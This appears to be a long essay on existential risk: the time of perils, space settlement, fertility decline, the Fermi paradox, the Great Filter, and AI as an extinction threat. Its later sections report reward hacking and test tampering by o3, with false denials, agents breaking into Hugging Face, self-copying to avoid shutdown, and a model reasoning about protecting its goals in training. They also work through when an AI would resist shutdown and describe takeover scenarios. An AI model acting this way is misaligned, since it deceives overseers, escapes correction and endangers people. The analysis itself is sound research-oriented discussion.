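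### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think the current risk is high also expect it to fall. They believe humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself but will be much safer once it learns to manage that power. This is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

If the perilous period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, the chance of surviving it is (1 − r)^N. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* illustrates why the length of the period matters. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend has a good chance of a long life afterwards, but if the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die before it ends.

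Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly. He argues that if powerful technology makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse. He examines three reasons for expecting otherwise.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would happen or how it would lower the risk enough. Global unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's survival and not only their own citizens'. But the government of a country with 5% of the world's people would then look after at most 20 times as many people, and India's or China's less than seven times as many. He thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

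The second reason is economic growth. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, existential risk is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is consumption, H is the output of work on safety, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the worst dangers come from new technology, not consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

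The third reason is space settlement, which Thorstad thinks would come too late. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but those are a tiny share of the risk. Anyone able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably get it to Mars too.

These objections show that nobody has established that the risk will fall soon, but not that it will stay high, and Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI would end the perilous period. He is also arguing about the value of reducing extinction risk today, which depends on humanity having a very long and safe future. Reaching launch capability requires much less. At a risk of 1 in 14 per century for three centuries and 1 in 1,000 after that, humanity has a 73% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk stayed at 1 in 14, the chance would be 0.06%.

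### What distance protects against

Once there are settlements around other stars, many disasters can no longer kill everyone. If each of k settlements has a chance p of being lost independently, and some disaster has a chance s of destroying them all together, the chance of losing everything is

s + (1 − s) × p^k

Suppose there are ten settlements, each with a 10% chance (p) of dying out independently, and a 1% chance (s) of a disaster that destroys them all. The chance that all ten die out independently is about one in ten billion. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared disaster, and building more settlements won't reduce it.

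In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) sorts disasters by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, climate disasters and nuclear war threaten one planet. Exploding stars and violent flares can threaten one star system or several neighbouring ones, but not a whole galaxy. A third group, which might spread everywhere, includes hostile self-replicating probes, vacuum decay and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter on contact.

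Ord puts disease, war and tyranny somewhere in between, because a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another one does. *Space settlement and the time of perils* responds that some settlers would cut themselves off deliberately. A harmful idea or computer virus sent by radio can't do much to people who refuse to listen, and attacking a distant, isolated settlement would be difficult and usually pointless. This argument is plausible for settlements around other stars but much less so for those within the solar system. One commenter notes that today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements that close might also depend on Earth for machinery, so a disaster on Earth could slowly kill them too.

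Every extra settlement is another place where a galaxy-wide disaster could begin, which is part of the case for a ban. JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, puts the chance that such dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, depending on the day. That estimate rests on physics that nobody has worked out. The essay also suggests that advanced societies might all agree not to risk everyone's destruction, but a single society that disagreed would be enough to put everyone at risk.

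A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that very fast probes flying apart could put some settlements permanently out of reach of any shared disaster. The expansion of the universe might eventually isolate settlements in distant galaxies this way, but it can't isolate those within the Milky Way, where gravity holds the stars together and a disaster spreading at the speed of light would reach all of them within about 100,000 years.

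### Running out of people

Humanity could also disappear without a catastrophe if people have too few children. Dougan (2026) argues in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that current trends lead to this outcome. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The world average fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and China's is now about 1.0. India, the most populous country, is slightly below replacement.

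Demographers broadly agree that the world's population will peak this century. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084 and about 1.8 births per woman in 2100. Forecasters writing in *The Lancet* expect a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064 and 1.66 births per woman by 2100. The UN has repeatedly lowered its forecasts, and Dougan thinks it will have to lower them again.

His own forecast extends much further. He fits a curve to past fertility and projects that it will settle at about 1.35 in the 2200s. Each generation would then be 1.35/2.1, or 64%, the size of the one before. With 29 years to a generation, the population would fall by a factor of ten about every 150 years, reaching ten million in 2549 and 10,000 around 3000. If fertility settled at 0.6, a figure he gives for South Korea, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434.

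The arithmetic is right, but the forecast depends on a single worldwide fertility rate staying constant for centuries. A curve fitted to about 60 years of data is weak evidence of what people will want in the year 2800. The paper also has some careless errors. For example, it gives the fall in world fertility since 2016 as 15% a year, which would have brought the rate below 1 by 2023. Dougan dismisses artificial ways of raising the population because he expects people to reject them as unethical, but he offers little evidence that everyone would.

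The biggest problem is that a single average hides differences between groups. Some communities, including the Amish in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, have far more children than the people around them. If enough of those children stay and have large families too, these groups make up a growing share of the population and eventually raise the average again.

Suppose a group of one million keeps growing at 1% a year, after subtracting everyone who leaves, while the other eight billion people decline at Dougan's rate. The group would outnumber everyone else in about 360 years, with around 35 million members, and the total population would start growing again within another 20 years. Extinction would require every such group to stop growing and no new one to replace it.

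High-fertility groups depend on the hospitals, markets and security of the societies around them, and their birth rates may fall, as they have in most of the world, when their members gain more choices. But this would have to happen to all of them, and smaller populations would leave plenty of land and housing for anyone who wanted a large family.

Low fertility is therefore more likely to delay a launch than to prevent one forever. Dougan suggests that a shrinking, ageing population might lose the "critical mass" of innovators and workers that interstellar travel needs. Machines could do much of that work. Without them, a launch would depend on the descendants of the people who kept having children, and some of today's fastest-growing communities are among the least interested in advanced technology.

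## What the empty sky says about civilisations like ours

Humanity may not be the first species to face these dangers. The Milky Way is roughly 10 billion years old, and a civilisation that kept launching spacecraft could settle it in about 300 million years or less. If civilisations like ours had often arisen and reliably spread, at least one should have reached our solar system long ago, but nobody has found any sign that one did.

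Let N be the number of civilisations that arose early enough to have reached us by now, and f the chance that each of them spread through the galaxy. If their fates were independent, the chance that none did is

(1 − f)^N

If 1,000 civilisations came before us and each had an independent 1% chance of transforming the galaxy, the chance that none did is about 0.004%. An empty galaxy therefore strongly suggests that either the number of earlier civilisations or each one's chance of transforming the galaxy was very small. With 1,000 earlier civilisations, each one's chance would have to be about 1 in 1,400 for an even chance of an empty galaxy. The claim that humanity would transform the galaxy within a billion years puts our own chance close to 1, leaving AI aside. Anyone who believes this, and also believes that humanity is typical, has to conclude that practically no civilisations came before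 us.

The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence than the absence of radio signals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) points out that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled to have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky. A civilisation that had settled most of the galaxy would be much harder to miss.

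### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, an essay he first put online in 1996, Hanson gave that name to whatever keeps the galaxy empty. He lists nine steps on the way to a galaxy full of life: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilisation like ours, and an explosion of colonisation. At least one of these must be far less likely than it looks, because none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such an explosion.

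If the improbable step is an early one, such as the first cell, N is tiny and humanity has already passed the filter. If the step is still ahead of us, N could be large, but almost every civilisation fails before it spreads. Hanson therefore thinks that the easier it was for life to get this far, the worse our prospects are.

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that Mars is sterile. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common in the galaxy, which would make a filter in our future more likely. A fossil of a complex animal would be worse news than a fossil microbe, because it would make more of the early steps look easy.

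How much the empty sky should worry us depends mainly on how common we thought civilisations were before we looked. Suppose that there were either 1,000 earlier civilisations or none, and that f is either 10% or 1 in 10,000, with both values of f equally likely before we look. An empty galaxy practically rules out the combination of 1,000 civilisations and an f of 10%. If 1,000 civilisations and none were equally likely to begin with, the chance that f is the low value rises from 50% to 66%. If finding life on Mars had already led us to think 1,000 civilisations 90% likely, that chance rises to 90%. If biologists had good reason to think 1,000 civilisations only 10% likely, it rises to just 52%.

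Bostrom adds that a filter in our future would have to stop virtually every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, since some civilisations would escape them by luck. Collapses that a civilisation can recover from are also poor candidates, because a delay of a few thousand years makes no difference. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers.

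### Why best guesses mislead

Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation. It multiplies seven quantities to give the number that are detectable in the galaxy at any one time:

stars formed per year × share of stars with planets × habitable planets per system × share of those that develop life × share of those that develop intelligence × share of those that become detectable × years for which they remain detectable

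Several factors in the Drake equation are almost pure guesswork. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor and ignoring how uncertain that guess is.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a made-up example to show how calculating only with averages can hide the chance of an empty galaxy. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

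They then did the same for the real equation. First they randomly combined published estimates of each factor. The average result was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but about 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one. Next they used their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. The average was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before considering evidence from the sky, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

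The evidence from the sky raises both figures, by amounts that depend on the evidence used. Finding nothing at 1,000 stars raises the 52% only to 53%. Finding nobody within about 59 light-years raises it to 57%. The fact that no settlement has reached us raises it to 99.6%, though settlement fits awkwardly into the Drake equation, which assumes a steady number of civilisations.

They conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. When a product of several factors turns out to be smaller than expected, the most uncertain factor is the most likely reason. Depending on the evidence used, their median estimate for the share of planets that develop life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median for how long civilisations last falls by at most about half.

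This depends on how uncertain we are about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues assume a typical error of 50 orders of magnitude in the rate, around a median of once per habitable planet. They chose such a wide range because, if a molecule has to form by chance, the waiting time can grow exponentially with its size. Their assumption implies a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in ten billion. With a typical error of five orders of magnitude, which is still enormous, the chance would be 2%. They acknowledge that their conclusion about the filter could reverse if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

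Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel raised another criticism, showing that the reasoning changes if the fates of different planets are strongly correlated. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of such correlation, life travelling between planets and bursts of radiation sterilising many at once, and found that neither made much difference. Their general point about best guesses holds despite both criticisms. The 30% from published estimates doesn't depend on the 50 orders of magnitude, and it is high enough that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone.

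### Hard steps

One argument that early steps were improbable comes from their timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so the few species that develop it tend to do so late.

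In this model, a "hard step" is one whose average waiting time is much longer than the time available. If all the hard steps are completed in time, each takes about the same time on average, however hard it is. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks in order. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar almost always fails. When he succeeds, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes on average, with about 14 minutes left at the end.

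Earth's history roughly fits this pattern. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 840 million years, and the longest gaps are only two or three times as long as the shortest. Each also seems to have happened just once.

They nevertheless doubt that any of the five was hard. An event can look unique because the other lineages in which it happened died out and left no trace. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis over a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long treated this as unique until they learned that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only about 100 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died in the distant past, we would probably never have known. A successful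 lineage can also prevent repeats, either by outcompeting newcomers or by changing the planet. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life could no longer start the way it first had.

Mills and colleagues offer a different explanation for the timing, in which changes in the planet determined when humans could evolve. Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex animals for most of its history, and humans appeared reasonably soon after conditions allowed it. This explanation removes Carter's coincidence. They present it as a testable alternative to hard steps, not as a disproof of them.

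If they are right, one reason for thinking the filter is behind us becomes much weaker. That would be bad news by Hanson's logic, but two large unknowns would remain. Nobody has watched life begin from lifeless chemicals, so its first appearance could still be extraordinarily rare. We also don't know how many planets go through environmental changes like Earth's. A planet that never builds up oxygen may never get animals, even if evolution would readily produce them with oxygen.

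### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a hard-steps model to give a different explanation for the empty sky, starting from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If advanced life needs n hard steps, a planet's chance of producing it grows as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times longer. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars. On most of the paper's assumptions, over 99% of it would appear after today.

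"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" argues that humanity appeared early because new civilisations can only arise before others fill the universe. In its model, "grabby" civilisations expand steadily, visibly change the space they control and never die out on their own. They eventually leave no empty space where a new civilisation could arise, so any species that sees an empty sky must be early.

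The model has three parameters:

- **The power n**, which describes how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilisations rises with time. Earth's history suggests something between 3 and 12, and they use 6 as a middle value.
- **The timescale** on which these civilisations appear. They estimate it by treating today as a typical date for one to begin, since humanity might soon produce one.
- **The speed of expansion**, which they put above about a third of the speed of light because we see no alien regions. If aliens expand nearly as fast as light, most places from which we could have seen them coming are places from which they would already have arrived.

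With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The first claim sets aside alien interference, but settlers who took 300 million years to cross the Milky Way might meet another civilisation before they finished.

The model also links humanity's prospects to the number of quieter civilisations. Suppose only one civilisation in R becomes grabby. R would have to be over 10,000 for even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, and over 10 million for one to be active now, even if each lasted a million years. So if humanity is typical and has a decent chance of expanding, there has probably never been another civilisation in the Milky Way. However, Hanson and colleagues note that some philosophers favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This would favour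 a large R, with many civilisations, almost none of which expand.

The puzzle that motivates the model may not be real. The date when we appeared is much less surprising if planets around small stars are mostly uninhabitable, perhaps because flares strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might develop in many ways, including on ocean worlds that would avoid most of these problems. But they need the power n to be fairly high, and they lose their reason for expecting that if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps.

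The evidence for the model is also mostly indirect. A universe with very fast grabby civilisations and a universe with none would look the same to us today. Hanson and colleagues call the model "plausibly over-simplified", since it assumes that all civilisations expand at the same speed and never stop. The model does show that an empty sky is compatible with a good chance of expansion, as long as civilisations are rare enough.

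### What searches could have missed

All of this assumes that astronomers would notice a settled galaxy. The most general way to find one is to look for its heat. A civilisation must eventually give off all the energy it uses, and Wright and colleagues argue that most of it would leave as mid-infrared light. In their G-HAT survey, they looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies, using data from NASA's WISE satellite. No galaxy had a civilisation using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight, and only a few were consistent with one using more than 50%.

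That is good evidence against the large-scale capture of starlight. But we can infer little from it about whether anyone has transformed a galaxy in the weaker sense used here, because factories at most of a galaxy's usable stars could run on a tiny fraction of the light, and the survey would have missed them.

Astronomers have also searched for Dyson swarms around individual stars. In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) picked out seven candidates from about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. All seven are small red stars that seemed to give off too much mid-infrared light, as if something were absorbing 7% to 17% of their output and re-emitting it as heat.

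Follow-up work has explained most of the excess. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of the stars show a dusty galaxy almost directly behind each one. WISE's images are too blurred to separate the star from the galaxy. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that an active galaxy accounts for a third candidate, with strong signs of contamination in two more and weaker signs in the other two. The third *Project Hephaistos* paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stars otherwise look ordinary. A later candidate, labelled I, has no obvious galaxy behind it, but nobody has yet observed it closely enough to rule one out.

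The original team expected only two or three such coincidences because they mistakenly applied the expected rate, about 1.2 per 100,000 stars, to just the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues think this is too many, because other checks would have removed some, but they also think faint, dusty galaxies could plausibly explain all seven candidates.

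Small probes would be much harder to find than Dyson swarms. Ivliev expects quiet expansion to show up as old artefacts, small-scale mining and perhaps stores of preserved life. He treats their apparent absence as evidence that no civilisation able to automate its industry ever arose within reach of us. But nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly enough to justify that conclusion. Telescopes can't pick out a dormant 10 kg object in the asteroid belt, and Hanson concedes that even small colonies there could be hard to detect.

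The possibility that we would miss settlers limits what we can infer from an apparently empty sky. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all settlers would be too quiet for us to detect. Then 1,000 civilisations (N), each with a 1% chance of spreading (f), would leave the sky looking empty about 10% of the time, compared with 0.004% if we could always detect settlers. An empty-looking sky would still favour a small N or a small f, but by a factor of at most ten.

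### AI as the filter

AI looks like the kind of technology Bostrom described, which nearly every advanced civilisation would discover. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI could be the filter. Garrett, a radio astronomer who also worked on the Dyson-swarm follow-up, reasons that AI improves very quickly because it depends mostly on computing, while settling other planets is slow because it requires energy, materials and people who can survive there. He therefore expects almost every civilisation to develop superintelligence while it still lives on one planet.

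Disaster could then come in two ways. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war that destroys both them and their machines. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

Garrett concludes that civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years after they become able to communicate by radio. He gets this from how long he thinks it takes to develop AI and settle other planets, not from observations, and then checks it against the Drake equation. He puts the product of the first three factors at 0.1 and gives the next three an optimistic combined value of 0.1. The number of civilisations at any one time is then

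0.01 × L

where L is their lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two in the whole galaxy, which fits the failure to find any signals.

But many other lifetimes would also explain the silence. If L were 10,000 years, there would be 100 civilisations among a few hundred billion stars, and current searches could easily miss all of them. Garrett also chose optimistic values for the biological factors, and says that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. With those smaller values, the galaxy would be quiet even if AI were harmless.

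His figures pose a much bigger problem when applied to the galaxy's whole history. They imply one new civilisation every century, or 100 million in 10 billion years if the rate was constant. For an even chance that none of them filled the galaxy, each could have had at most about a 1 in 140 million chance of doing so. If AI destroyed 99.99% of them before they could spread, 10,000 would still have been left. Garrett's argument requires AI to destroy civilisations more reliably than anyone has given reason to expect.

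Garrett's explanation also requires that almost no AI that killed its makers ever wanted to expand into space. Such an AI could send out probes of its own, and it would not need air, food or company. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not be expansionist, because it need not have evolved as living things did. The forum post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding. A commenter on *The Dark Planet* thinks an AI might prefer to explore simulated worlds at home.

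If a civilisation has a chance s of surviving and spreading, and a chance m of being killed by an AI that then spreads, f in the same formula is s + m. An empty galaxy suggests that either s + m or N is small, but it gives no information about how s + m divides between the two outcomes. A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes this point against someone who was reassured by the lack of alien AIs. The lack of surviving alien civilisations is just as striking, so it would be wrong to consider only the missing AIs.

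An engineered disease would explain an empty sky more simply than AI would, because it kills without leaving a successor. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) assumes that a million people can each release such a disease, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation. At that rate, half of all civilisations end within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ lasts 56,000 years. Even so, disease wouldn't explain the empty sky if civilisations built starships within the first 500 years, because about 61% would survive that long.

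Some AI disasters would leave the sky just as dark. The table sorts the main possibilities by what distant astronomers would see.

| What happens | What the sky would show |
|---|---|
| People use AI in a war or to make a disease, everyone dies and the machines stop | Nothing |
| AI kills its makers but can't keep its own power stations and factories running | Nothing |
| AI kills its makers, survives and stays at home | Nothing, unless it captures much of its star's light |
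| AI takes over, leaves its makers alive and prevents launches | Nothing, with the same exception |
| AI kills its makers and spreads with small probes that use little energy | Probably nothing that current searches would notice |
| AI kills its makers and captures starlight across its galaxy | A strong infrared glow |
| AI in another galaxy spreads at nearly the speed of light | Nothing until shortly before it arrives |

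The first two rows are the simplest explanations for silence, because they don't depend on an AI's goals. They also least resemble the usual picture of a superintelligence that outwits and replaces its makers. An AI that could outlive everyone would have to generate its own power, mine its own materials and repair its own machines, which is much of what it would need to build a starship.

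## How AI could kill everyone

To outlive humanity, an AI would need factories and power stations that it could run alone, a reason to let people die, and enough power to overcome them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would have the reason and the power. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and Soares runs it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes MIRI's position that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

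Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that outperform people at planning, research and engineering.
2. Training gives those systems goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Almost any such goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. The systems prevail over human resistance.
5. Everyone dies.

Bostrom made most of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, later turned it into a list of premises so that readers could put a probability on each. The list ends with humanity permanently losing power, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not people survive it. Even if all his premises are true, showing that everyone would die takes a further argument.

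### Systems more capable than people

In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer no. They worry about later AI systems, a problem Yudkowsky has worked on since 2001 and Soares since 2013, long before ChatGPT existed.

An AI could be dangerous without being better than people at everything. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, says the skills that matter most are strategic reasoning, persuasion and manipulation, inventing new technology, and programming and hacking. An AI that couldn't do physical tasks might still be a threat if it could design a virus and persuade someone to make it.

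Some critics doubt that AI will get that far. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in September 2026 that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough to produce superintelligence. AI companies reply that their models will reach it by programming better versions of themselves. Newport says futurists have promoted this idea since the 1960s without dealing with the technical details.

Will Douglas Heaven, a senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review, is more dismissive. In the magazine's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026), a set of answers to readers' questions, he accepts that AI might kill some people, for example through a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, but says it will not kill everyone. According to Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, a fuller version of the same discussion, he thinks extinction stories have no connection with what the technology can do or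 where it is heading. He also worries that they distract people from more urgent problems with AI and the companies that make it.

His colleague Grace Huckins agrees that extinction is unlikely but takes the risk more seriously. Huckins points out that the people who warn of extinction have been uncomfortably accurate in recent years about how capable AI would become and how hard it would be to make it behave as intended.

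Heaven is right about present systems but less convincing about where the technology is heading. AI already produces new mathematics and does much of the programming at the companies that develop it, and research and programming are both on Bengio's list. Newport may be right that language models alone will never be enough, but developers can try other methods. The second claim also only requires superintelligence to arrive before anyone can launch a starship, which may be centuries away.

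### Goals that nobody chose

A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to improve the model's score. Developers decide what earns a high score, but they don't write the model's goals. In ordinary software, Heaven writes, programmers can put rules about acceptable behaviour directly into the code. With a language model, they have to instil the behaviour through training, for example by rewarding actions they approve of or giving the model a written list of principles.

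AIs with very different goals can earn the same score in training. Suppose graders reward an assistant for answers that look helpful. One possible assistant wants to help people, another wants the graders' approval, and a third wants the highest score it can get. All three will behave alike as long as being helpful is the best way to score well. They will behave differently once the assistant can fool the graders or take over the computer that records the scores, and by then it may be too late to find out which one the training produced.

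Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that no known law makes gradient descent likely to produce a caring mind. No known law makes it unlikely either, and they acknowledge that training might happen to produce something like happiness and a wish for more of it.

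Language models also offer a reason for hope that has no parallel in evolution, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values. In *Transcript*, a 2023 question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky calls this a distant glimmer of hope. An AI that predicts what people will do must know something about how they make decisions, and researchers might be able to find human values within that knowledge. But he thinks this would be very hard, because morality isn't a separate, labelled part of how people think. Even an AI that understood morality perfectly might not act on it.

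There is now good evidence that models can learn to pursue a score in ways their developers don't want. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described an early case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 about this kind of cheating, the model answered ten times out of ten that the user didn't want it.

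In a more serious case in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and was not part of the test, to get a good result. Heaven says that many of the agents faced an impossible task, and that models in that position may try anything that could achieve their goal. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* adds that models in laboratory tests have learned to seek power and have tried to avoid shutdown, for instance by attempting to copy themselves to another server.

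These cases show that a model can understand what people want and still do something else. They are much weaker evidence that a model has lasting goals of its own. An AI that cheats on a test may have no goals that last beyond the test, and researchers often design shutdown experiments to provoke bad behaviour.

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported something closer to a lasting goal in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). GLM-5.3, a language model from China, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning.

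If a model did this reliably, training would be a poor way to correct it. The model could behave well whenever that would protect its goals, and its high scores would then leave those goals unchanged. But Apollo saw this reasoning only occasionally, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its behaviour.

Training will probably give advanced systems at least some unintended goals, but the evidence doesn't establish that those goals would be bad enough to put the systems in conflict with humanity. Developers may also get better at preventing such goals. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026).

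### Why unintended goals could lead to conflict

An AI could be dangerous without hating people. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, an idea he calls instrumental convergence. Whether an AI's goal is to cure cancer or make paper clips, it will probably do better with more money, computers and energy. It will also do better if nobody switches it off or changes its goal.

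A simple calculation shows when an AI would resist shutdown. Let b be the chance that its goal comes about if it lets people turn it off. If it resists and wins, the chance is a, and if it resists and loses, the chance is c. With a probability s of winning, an AI that cares only about its goal will resist when

s × a + (1 − s) × c > b

Suppose a is 90%, b is 30% and c is zero. The AI should resist only if its chance of winning is above one in three. An AI with a one-in-ten chance would cooperate, while a more powerful AI with the same goal and an even chance would resist. Good behaviour by a weak AI is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

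The same calculation suggests ways to avoid conflict. If people would keep working towards an AI's goal without it, b is nearly as high as a, and the AI has little to gain by resisting. An AI also has little to gain if its goal is small and soon over, such as booking a flight by Friday. The formula also leaves out anything else the AI might care about. An AI that strongly objected to deceiving or harming people might accept shutdown even if it were sure to win.

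So "most goals" is too strong if it includes modest ones. The argument works best for an AI that pursues an outcome over a long period, wants as much of it as possible, and has few scruples about how to get it. An agent that can work on a project for months without supervision is worth more than one that gives up at the first obstacle, so developers have a commercial reason to build in the first property, but no similar reason to want the other two.

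### Whether people could stop it

Yudkowsky asks people to imagine the AI as a civilisation of a billion copies of John von Neumann, the brilliant 20th-century mathematician, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and starting with only an internet connection. At that speed, a year of thought would take 53 minutes. People would seem unbearably slow, so the AI would want machines of its own. It could start by getting people to help, and Yudkowsky expects that many would be willing. They would make the first parts of an extremely small and precise factory, which would then make everything else, so the AI would no longer need people.

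One of the podcast's hosts objected that robots aren't good enough for this. Yudkowsky replied that a smarter mind could invent the missing technology, just as humans invented tools that chimpanzees never could.

An AI that thought faster than people would still have to wait a week for a week-long experiment, and it would have to test a new kind of factory before relying on it. The slow progress towards machines that copy themselves suggests that building things from raw materials involves many practical problems that cleverness alone can't solve. But an AI could also use existing factories, robots and weapons. In one scenario that Hindustan Times describes, an AI secretly spreads a biological weapon and then triggers it with a chemical spray. In another, it tricks two nuclear powers into a war.

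AI might take over without a fight. Companies and governments could give it one job after another because it did each one better, until people no longer had any real say in how the world worked. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future (2026) who helped develop this idea, called "gradual disempowerment", thinks it could end in extinction, just as a sudden revolt could.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole way of thinking about AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that nobody should treat it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They don't mean that it's unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

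They argue first that an invention takes much longer to change the world than to get working in a laboratory. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be slower still. People would therefore have time to notice problems and fix them.

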